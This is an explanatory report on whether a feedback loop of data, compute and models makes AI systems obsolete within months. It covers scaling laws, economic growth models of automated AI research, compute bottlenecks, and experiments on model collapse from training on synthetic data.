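# Does a feedback loop of data, compute and models make AI systems obsolete within months?

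## What the claim says and what would count as obsolete

Large language models are computer programs that learn from text how to continue a piece of text, which lets them answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, called frontier models. New models appear so often that one at the top of the rankings in spring may trail by autumn. One popular explanation is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its input. More data and computing power produce a better model, which attracts more data and money for building the next one. People who hold this view often add that the loop runs so fast that any AI system is obsolete within months.

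News coverage tends to report that AI models quickly become obsolete without mentioning the feedback loop. In September, the technology journalist Christian Cawley (2026), in *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed*, asked what this rapid turnover means for companies that spend millions on AI. In November, Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that an AI model has a half-life of six weeks, according to figures from Vercel, a company that hosts web applications. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* gives a typical anecdote. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early 2026, and within a week the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, which many people on social media called a cut-price Opus.

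The idea of the loop comes from the companies. OpenAI (2026) called it a flywheel when announcing a $122 billion funding round in March, saying that more compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) leads to more intelligent models, which lead to better products, which bring users, revenue and cash to reinvest. In January, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), had summarized it as "The cycle compounds" in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*.

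The strongest version of the claim has three parts. First, a model in use gives its maker new data, money and research labour. Second, the maker uses them to build a successor so much better, and so soon, that the old model loses its value within months. Third, the successor brings in more of all three, so each turn of the loop takes less time than the one before. Someone who accepts one part can easily accept the others without separate evidence.

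### How a model learns

A language model is a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are random too. Training software then goes through real text and, at each token, adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The error on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. This is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for one in two, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Over trillions of tokens the average error falls, and the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

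Developers call this stage pre-training. The model then learns from examples of good answers and through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely.

Models learn from data, so a model trained on no Swahili will not write it, however many chips its maker owns. Compute limits how large a model can be and how much data it can be trained on. A common rule of thumb puts pre-training at six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and doubling both quadruples that number. Researchers also need compute to try out ideas, and so does every answer to a user, so running a popular model leaves fewer chips for developing its successor.

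Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking scheme. Once models get nearly every problem right, a benchmark can no longer show which is better. Scores also depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model went from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar puzzle games. Engineers achieved this without changing the model, by improving how the software kept earlier reasoning and managed context.

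### The loop, link by link

A company releases a model to users. It gets usage data, synthetic data, revenue and research help from the model, and uses these for a larger or better training run. That run produces a successor, which the company also releases to users. The four inputs work quite differently and take different amounts of time.

Usage data records what people ask for, what they correct and where they give up. OpenAI described its value modestly, saying that product use shows the company where customers have difficulty and that this feedback helps shape research. The feedback gives researchers information to act on rather than a large amount of new text for training.

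Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model has produced, can arrive sooner. Without involving users, a company can have its current model write a million solutions, keep those that pass a check and train the next model on them. A rival can also buy access to a model and train its own on the answers, a practice called distillation. According to Fast Company Middle East, one actor allegedly prompted Google's Gemini more than 100,000 times to work out what makes it powerful.

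Revenue is the part of the loop with the best figures, and it works slowly. Friar reported that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to over $20 billion. But Friar also wrote that securing first-rate compute requires commitments years in advance. If a model lasts only months, its sales can hardly have paid for the chips that train the next model. They help pay for a model several generations later, or help the company raise the money from investors now.

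AI can also help with research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers have to design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and bad behaviour, and merge the winning ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up everything. AI agents now do part of this work, and they also free up resources. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol helped optimise the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20 percent. If AI did nearly the whole job, the result would be recursive self-improvement, which Fortune (2026) defines as AI models designing and building the next generation with little human intervention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (discussed in Kahn, 2026) that AI might be one or two years from building its successor on its own.

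An AI system's successor need not be a new model trained from scratch. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that much of the progress now comes from further training after release, with variants appearing every week or two like software patches. Such variants take few resources to produce, and their frequency is weak evidence of how much better each version is.

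### Four ways to be obsolete

"Obsolete" can mean at least four things here.

- Overtaken: a newer model outscores it. Last year's phone is slower than this year's in every test and may still be in its owner's pocket.
- Dropped: its users have gone elsewhere, as people have left messaging apps that still work perfectly well.
- Withdrawn: its maker has switched it off. Publishers of online games do this when they close the servers, sometimes with people still playing.
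- Redesigned: makers have stopped using its architecture, the mathematical design of which any particular model is one trained version. Film cameras went this way when digital sensors arrived.

Models often lose their lead but keep their customers. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gives benchmark leads a half-life of six to twelve months, but no such half-life to switching costs. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which companies have built so deeply into their software pipelines and compliance rules that swapping the model does not displace the tool. Vercel's six-week figure measures where traffic goes and PitchBook's measures benchmark scores, so the two do not conflict. Some developers may also be able to switch models by changing a line of code, which a bank with a compliance department cannot do.

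A stronger model can also lose customers to a weaker, cheaper one. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. Customers whose work Luna does well enough then had a reason to leave a stronger, more expensive model, even if no other model had outscored it.

Whether a developer can withdraw a model depends on who holds the copies. When Z.ai released GLM-5, people downloaded it, compressed it and published a version that runs without an internet connection. Those copies will keep working however many successors Z.ai releases. A company could also retire ten models in a row that all share one architecture. Each model would then be obsolete within months, but the architecture would still be in use.

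### Turnover, acceleration and cause

The claim also runs together three propositions, and each could be true without the next:

1. Turnover is fast. Models become obsolete, in some stated sense, within months.
2. Progress is accelerating. The rate of improvement is itself rising.
3. The loop is the cause. Data, money and research help from existing models produce the pace.

The claim about turnover is the simplest to check. It would be false if models typically kept the top benchmark score, or most of their users, for years. Each sense of "obsolete" needs separate data, though, because the time between a model losing the top score and its maker shutting it down varies.

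The leading AI model can be replaced often even if progress is not accelerating. If five companies each release one model a year, evenly spaced, and each release beats everything before it, the lead changes about every ten weeks. This could continue indefinitely with progress at a constant speed. With ten companies, each model would lead for half as long, even if the best available model improved no faster over the year.

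Growth accelerates only if its rate rises. If a quantity grows by doubling, its doubling time has to get shorter. A steady trend counts against the proposition, however steep it is. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute tripled from 2023 to 2024 and slightly more than tripled the year after, and revenue grew at much the same rate. Both grew enormously but accelerated very little. Two yearly steps are weak evidence, though, and neither compute nor revenue measures what models can do.

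The hardest part of the claim to settle is whether the loop causes the rapid obsolescence, because every link of the loop can exist while something else determines the speed. The obvious candidate is outside money. When OpenAI announced its $122 billion round, its revenue was $2 billion a month, so the round equalled about five years of sales at that rate. Investors may well be investing because they expect a loop, but their money did not come from the model's earnings. It is also hard to tell how much AI help speeds up research. Experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 as the use of coding agents rose, but OpenAI noted that its available compute had also grown a lot in the same period.

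Any of three observations would count against the loop as the cause: companies with few users and little revenue keeping up with the largest ones without copying them, progress continuing at the same rate after a link in the loop had broken, or growth in outside money and chips accounting for the whole improvement. Even if the loop is real, each turn may add too little to the next to speed up progress.

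### Good, Kurzweil and Allen

The argument is older than language models. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument is a reason to expect better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better they would be or how long they would take to design.

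Good's paper contains more of the modern claim than people usually quote. Good expected that what people and machines achieved together by about 1980 would encourage large grants for further development. The paper also raises the ethical question of whether to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine "when it becomes obsolete". But Good also pictured a machine that gradually improves itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment, which would leave no old model to retire.

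In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil supplied the missing rate. Kurzweil's law has two feedback loops. In the first, the methods that come out of one stage of a technology help to create the next, which gives exponential growth. In the second, people put more resources into the technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises, which is acceleration in the strict sense. Kurzweil's main evidence was the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers, which doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

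Kurzweil expected each paradigm, such as the vacuum tube or the shrinking transistor, to grow until it had used up its potential and then be replaced by another. This is obsolescence by redesign, and he thought the time between such shifts was halving every decade. His argument is weakest on the handover, because the record of five paradigms in computing hardware shows that a replacement arrived each time but doesn't explain why one must.

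In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review written with Greaves, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed Kurzweil's forecast that machine intelligence would far exceed all human intelligence by about 2045. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprints parts of the exchange, includes Allen's objection that the laws behind such forecasts are extrapolations from the past and "will work until they don't". Allen also argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because someone would have to write much smarter software, and he thought that science would first have to understand human cognition. He expected a "complexity brake" to slow that work. Wladawsky-Berger (2015) quotes his explanation that the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and the more often they have to revise what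 they thought they knew. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats one of his examples, that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight.

Kurzweil replied that Allen had confused one paradigm with the longer trend. Vacuum tubes did stop shrinking, but as they neared that limit, pressure grew to develop the next method. Kurzweil also compared the law to thermodynamics, where nobody can predict a single particle but the gas as a whole is highly predictable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a gas has an astronomical number of particles moving at random, while a technology has a handful of paradigms. Pressure to find a successor also does not guarantee that one exists.

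Language models gained broad abilities from training on text, without the detailed science of cognition that Allen thought necessary. Good guessed better in 1965 when he wrote that a detailed knowledge of semantics might not be needed, because the artificial neural network would largely take care of it. But the general worry behind Allen's brake, that each advance takes more effort than the last, does not depend on how brains work. Nathan Lambert holds a current version of it in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026). He grants that coding assistants are making AI research much easier and expects a year or more of rapid progress, but argues that this self-improvement, though real, does not lead to runaway progress.

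## Theory: when a feedback loop speeds up and when it levels off

A savings account has a feedback loop because the interest it earns also earns interest. At a constant 5 percent a year, though, the balance doubles about every 14 years, so its growth rate doesn't increase.

World population growth, by contrast, accelerated for a long time. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives some 1,100 years for the doubling from about 200 million people to 400 million, and 40 years for the doubling from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. Twice as many people could farm twice as much, and they also had more ideas about how to farm, so food production more than doubled.

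The general test is how many times a process's output doubles when the total input so far doubles. If the output doubles exactly once, growth is steady. If it doubles more than once, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if it doubles less than once, each takes more time. Davidson and colleagues add that acceleration can't go on forever, because any such process eventually approaches some limit and growth levels off in an S-shaped curve.

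For AI, how much each turn of the loop gives back differs between data and research.

### What more data buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. The best known is the Chinchilla law, from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022). They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the resulting errors to this formula:

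L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average error per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are fitted constants. E is the error that even an ideal model would make, since nobody can know for certain which word comes next. A/N^α is the extra error from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from training on a limited amount of text. More parameters and more data shrink these two terms towards zero, so L approaches E but never reaches it.

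The data penalty shrinks at a rate set by the exponent β, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 0.28. Multiplying the data by k divides the penalty by k^0.28, so halving the penalty takes about 12 times as much data (k = 2^(1/0.28)).

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" describes a model called Chinchilla, which was built to test the paper's results. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper's constants give it an error of about 1.94, made up of 1.69 for the floor, 0.08 for limited size and 0.16 for limited data. Reducing that 0.16 to 0.08 would take about 17 trillion tokens, and reducing it to 0.04 would take about 200 trillion. Each halving requires about 12 times as much data as the one before and reduces the error by half as much.

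A small fall in error can still matter a lot to users. The research group Forethought points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, yet it could write working code where GPT-2 mostly produced nonsense. The law predicts error, but not how a fall in error affects usefulness.

The factor of 12 is also probably too high. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got a β of about 0.37, so halving the data penalty takes 6.7 times as much data. The original team's fitting software had stopped before it found the best constants, and one of the team's lead authors confirmed the fault. The new fit also implies an optimum of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla used, whereas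 the original constants imply about 70. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the law to models trained on different text, with α and β forced to be equal, and got 0.35.

The estimate also depends on extrapolation. According to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well but becomes less accurate the further it is extended beyond the compute of the models it was fitted to. The figure of 200 trillion tokens is therefore best read as an indication of how steep the curve is.

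### A loop made of data

As a simple illustration of a data loop, suppose each model supplies the training data for the next one, and better models supply more. If we measure a model's quality by how small its data penalty is, quality grows as D^β. Suppose also that the data a model supplies grows as its quality to the power γ, which is D^(βγ). The exponent γ is invented for this example and represents how strongly better quality brings in more data.

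If β = 0.28 and γ = 2, halving the penalty brings in four times as much data, and βγ is 0.56. If the first turn of the loop multiplies the data by 10, the second multiplies it by 10^0.56, or 3.6, the third by 2.1 and the fourth by 1.5. The data levels off at a little under 200 times the starting amount. If γ is 4 instead, βγ is 1.12 and successive turns multiply the data by 10, 13, 18 and 25, so the loop accelerates.

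The threshold between speeding up and leveling off is βγ = 1, or a γ of about 3.6. At that value, halving the penalty requires 12 times the data and brings in the same amount. With the corrected β, the threshold for γ falls to about 2.7. If the company adds new data to its old data, a loop below the threshold slows down gradually instead of stopping, but the threshold is the same.

Users are unlikely to supply enough data to push a loop past that threshold. Even with the corrected β, they would have to provide nearly seven times as much data each time the penalty halved, and the number of users is limited. A model can generate text too, but the number of chips available to run it then limits the loop's speed. The generated text may also be poor, and the scaling law does not measure quality because it includes only the number of tokens.

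*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026), an economics paper, models a feedback loop that depends on what the data contains. In the model, businesses must estimate something that keeps changing, such as market demand, and each chooses between human labour and AI. Every choice adds a data point that future AI can learn from. AI's estimates are often better because they draw on the whole historical record, but for the same reason its choices mostly repeat patterns already there. People work from their own observations and experiments, so they tend to make more mistakes but also add more new information.

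What happens next depends on how AI-generated data compares with human data:

- If AI data is much better, adoption reinforces itself. More AI produces better data, which makes AI more attractive still.
- If AI data is much worse, the model can produce cycles. Good data draws businesses to AI, the AI's output degrades the data, and businesses turn back to people until the data recovers.
- If the two are similar, adoption settles at a single stable level.

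The paper's example of self-reinforcing adoption is AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by playing against itself. In that scenario, even a small fall in the cost of AI can take the economy from no adoption to complete adoption. For generative AI, however, the paper estimates from computer science experiments that AI-generated data has only 8 percent of the quality of human data. In that case, a large fall in cost at first raises AI's share of production to 100 percent, but the data then deteriorates and the share settles at about 70 percent.

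The conclusion depends heavily on that 8 percent, which comes from experiments in which models trained repeatedly on model output. The paper also assumes that everyone's output flows into one shared pool of data. But a company can choose what it trains on, and if it keeps only answers that pass a reliable check, it may be closer to the AlphaGo case. Experiments can test whether such checks work well enough.

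### When AI does the research

Better methods can get more out of the same data and chips. Chinchilla used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training data, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The gain came from an idea about how to divide compute between model size and training data, so a loop that produces ideas may do better than one that only produces data.

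Forethought explains the research loop with a toy example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double the software's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

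If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month. If this pattern never broke, there would be infinitely many doublings within 8 months. Real software would hit some physical limit first, but it could improve enormously before then. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the difficulty grows faster than the research staff.

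The general version comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of compute can do. (It has nothing to do with the constant A in the scaling law.) The equation is:

growth rate of A = c · A^(−b) · (research input)^λ

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent b measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If b is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient improves at half the rate for the same research effort. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. Doubling the staff doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 50 percent if λ is 0.6, because people duplicate each other's work.

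If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so research input is proportional to A. Substituting A for research input gives a growth rate proportional to A^(−b) · A^λ, or A^(λ−b). The growth rate then increases with A only if λ is greater than b. This condition is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/b.

Researchers can estimate the ratio r from historical data without measuring λ and b separately. When the number of human researchers grows at a steady rate, software efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so r is above 1 if efficiency grows faster than research effort. Efficiency then doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input.

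Small differences in b decide whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(b−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and b = 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 percent less time. With b = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 percent more. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months when b = 0.5 and 6.7 months when b = 0.75, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, take 45 months and 100 months respectively, so even the accelerating case is fairly slow when r is only a little above 1.

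### Estimates of r

Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The most relevant field is image recognition, where the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. With research effort measured by the number of researchers in the field, Epoch's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for how much data reinforcement learning needs, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together.

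Forethought then raises these numbers because improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains from better training, and because efficiency figures don't capture the full value of new abilities. Each of these factors might double r, so Forethought's best guess becomes 1 to 4. It cuts this range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was growing, and a software-only loop wouldn't have that growth. These adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as the differences between the fields.

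Forethought concludes that a software-only acceleration is "at least decently likely", though it isn't confident either way. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 50 percent chance that the software loop could accelerate progress by itself. Both assume that AI already does all the research, and neither accounts for human decisions to slow progress.

If r is below 1, progress can still be fast at first, even as it slows. Suppose software efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over the research, and r is 0.7. Forethought calculates that the next doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. A model released at the start of that year would look very outdated by the end, even though progress had been slowing throughout.

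The main evidence on the pessimistic side comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) summarize its finding in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*: industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at a stable rate. This finding quantifies the worry behind Paul Allen's complexity brake. AI research has also used up some easy gains, which came from discoveries a company can make only once. Tadepalli (2026) gives two examples in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, as with Chinchilla.

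Ideas get harder to find whenever b is above zero, but the loop still accelerates if b is below λ. Research on computer chips, for example, has needed more and more effort, yet Forethought reports that the cost of computing power has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending. It thinks this figure may be somewhat too high. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown faster than income per person, which suggests that b is above λ. Bloom and colleagues' finding rules out the assumption that a constant number of researchers will sustain constant exponential progress, but it doesn't show what happens when the number of researchers grows along with the software.

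Tadepalli's newer estimate of r divides the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimate is close to 1, the dividing line between a loop that speeds up and one that levels off.

Tadepalli also drops the assumption that AI can already do every research task, which adds a second condition. Efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, while capability widens the range of tasks they can do. If only efficiency improves, an enormous AI workforce ends up waiting for humans to finish the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more tasks. The returns on efficiency and capability both have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability at 3.45, so efficiency looks like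 the tighter limit. Both conditions hold in 49 percent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not a probability of the event. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from how fast efficiency is improving.

Cunningham and colleagues study today's loop, in which AI helps human researchers. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and find that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers say AI has made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points works out at about 9 percent per point. On this rough calculation the present loop falls short of the threshold, although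 they think the productivity gain per point is rising. This doesn't contradict Forethought's conclusion, which concerns a future in which AI does all the research.

### The compute bottleneck

A software loop might multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold while the supply of chips for their experiments stays the same. Adding researchers might then stop speeding up research, contrary to the assumption made so far.

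How much that matters depends on whether compute and labour are substitutes or complements. Substitutes can replace each other, as a dishwasher can replace a person washing up by hand. Bakers and ovens are complements because each needs the other, so a bakery with one oven gains something from a second baker but almost nothing from a twentieth.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with a σ below 1 are complements. Suppose σ is 0.5, and researchers and compute start out equal, with equal weight. If the number of researchers grows without limit while compute stays fixed, effective research effort only doubles. At a σ of 0, extra researchers add nothing.

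*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows how this changes the condition for acceleration. If compute and labour are substitutes, r > 1 is enough. If they are complements, the fixed supply of compute caps research effort, and progress can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves (b < 0 in the equation above). Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, a software-only explosion probably doesn't happen, even if estimates of r are high.

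Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing got much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably substitutes, but if they barely change the mix, the two are probably complements. The data had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu ran the calculation in two ways.

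In the basic version, research compute is just the amount of computation. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

The alternative version counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, and it gives an estimated σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour are perfect complements.

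The two versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Models grew so quickly that the cost of a test at close to full size rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. If researchers need calculations, which got cheaper, this suggests that companies are using compute in place of something else, but if they need frontier experiments, which got more expensive, it suggests that companies can't do without it.

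Forethought gives several replies to the bottleneck objection. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, so small experiments can stand in for large ones. A huge AI workforce could also catch bugs before a test starts, choose more promising tests and stop each one as soon as the answer is clear.

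The reply that experiments will need less compute fails if useful experiments have to be close to frontier size. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms increase the effective compute for research and for training by the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments a company can run doesn't change. The reply that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments is stronger, but being able to extrapolate from a thousandth of the scale helps only once. To keep removing the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

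The existing data aren't enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10 percent. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the result for frontier experiments could be badly distorted. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that companies randomly give some teams extra staff and others extra compute, then compare the results.

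Fixed compute may slow progress even when experiments are plentiful. Cunningham and colleagues describe work by Hans Gundlach and others which found that past algorithmic improvements have mostly helped at large scale. If better algorithms need bigger training runs to show their value, a company with a fixed stock of chips would eventually run out of gains. Training the most powerful models can also occupy large data centres for months. Forethought answers that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make the next run three times shorter and leave a tenfold gain for a better model.

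A wider loop, in which AI also designs and builds chips, would not be limited by a fixed supply of chips. Davidson and colleagues think it is more likely to accelerate than a loop of software alone. They put the chance that each added loop would accelerate by itself at about 65 percent for chip design and 80 percent for chip production. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the wider economic loops to be slower, so these loops are a poor explanation for models becoming obsolete within months.

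### Fast turnover without a loop

The growth equation also has a solution in which AI contributes nothing to research. If outside investors fund a human research effort that grows at a steady exponential rate, software efficiency also grows exponentially, at r times that rate.

In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency, research staff and the compute for experiments each triple every year, which makes r about 1. At that pace, the compute needed for the same work falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. Training compute has meanwhile grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Together, the two trends give a new model more than three times the effective training compute of one from six months earlier. Models would therefore soon be out of date at a steady rate of progress, without needing a feedback loop.

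The two explanations imply different outcomes if outside investment stopped growing. If λ = b = 0.6, for example, r is exactly 1. Without a feedback loop, research effort would stay fixed while ideas got harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency would take about 50 percent longer than the last. If AI did all the research and compute did not limit it, each doubling would take the same time.

While investment is still growing, the two are much harder to tell apart. Even a measured acceleration would not prove there is a loop, because faster growth in investment could also cause it. If r was 1 and investors went from doubling the research effort every year to quadrupling it, software would also go from doubling every year to quadrupling.

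That investment may itself be part of a feedback loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue, and a better model can raise those expectations. If investors would have paid anyway, because they feared missing out or had money to place, the growth came from outside the loop. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would need to estimate how much more easily a company raises money when its models improve, which Cunningham and colleagues list among the data still missing.

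## Experiments: does data from models and their users make better models?

The scaling law includes the number of training tokens but not their quality. Quality matters in a data loop because the new data come from the previous model or its users. Researchers have trained models on raw model output, on output that passed a check, and on records of how users responded, with very different results.

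### Unfiltered model output

If each model trains on text written by the one before, the models can get steadily worse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this model collapse and attributes it mainly to sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in human writing is about some rare subject. Even if a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, a sample of 1,000 of its sentences has about a 37 percent chance of missing the subject, and a successor trained only on that sample can't learn about it. Each generation runs the same risk. Rare subjects disappear first, and eventually the models produce only a narrow range of text. Imperfect training makes this worse, because each model also learns its predecessor's mistakes.

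To test this, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next generation of the model on these continuations, which together were as long as the original dataset. They continued for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

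Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average error per token, and a perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. When no original text remained in the training data, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. By the ninth generation, the model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

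In a second version, the team put a random 10 percent of the original data back in at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. This version also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original data may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that much of the decline in the first version came from discarding the original text, which a company has no reason to do. Even the worst models, at a perplexity of around 60, did far better on the articles than OPT-125m had before it trained on them.

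*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing old data with keeping it. The team trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. The next model trained either on the new stories alone or on everything collected so far. At every model size, the error rose over the generations when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. To check whether the larger dataset alone explained the difference, the team also tried replacing the data with purely synthetic datasets that grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, but more slowly than when the dataset stayed the same size.

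The reason can be seen in a simplified mathematical model where each generation fits a straight line to the last one's output. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so 100 rounds add 100 times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is an ever smaller share of the whole, and the error added in round i shrinks as 1/i². The total then never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error, however many rounds follow. With purely synthetic datasets that grow at the same pace, the error added shrinks only as 1/i, so the total reaches about 5.2 times the first round's error after 100 rounds and grows without limit.

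The result is only partly reassuring. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories, so the experiment's "real" data were already synthetic. When the team trained image models on photographs of faces, the error rose slowly even with accumulated data, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. A bounded error also means only that the loop does no serious harm. For the loop to drive progress, each generation's data has to make the next one better. Some of the language models did improve slightly, but they also got more training steps as the dataset grew.

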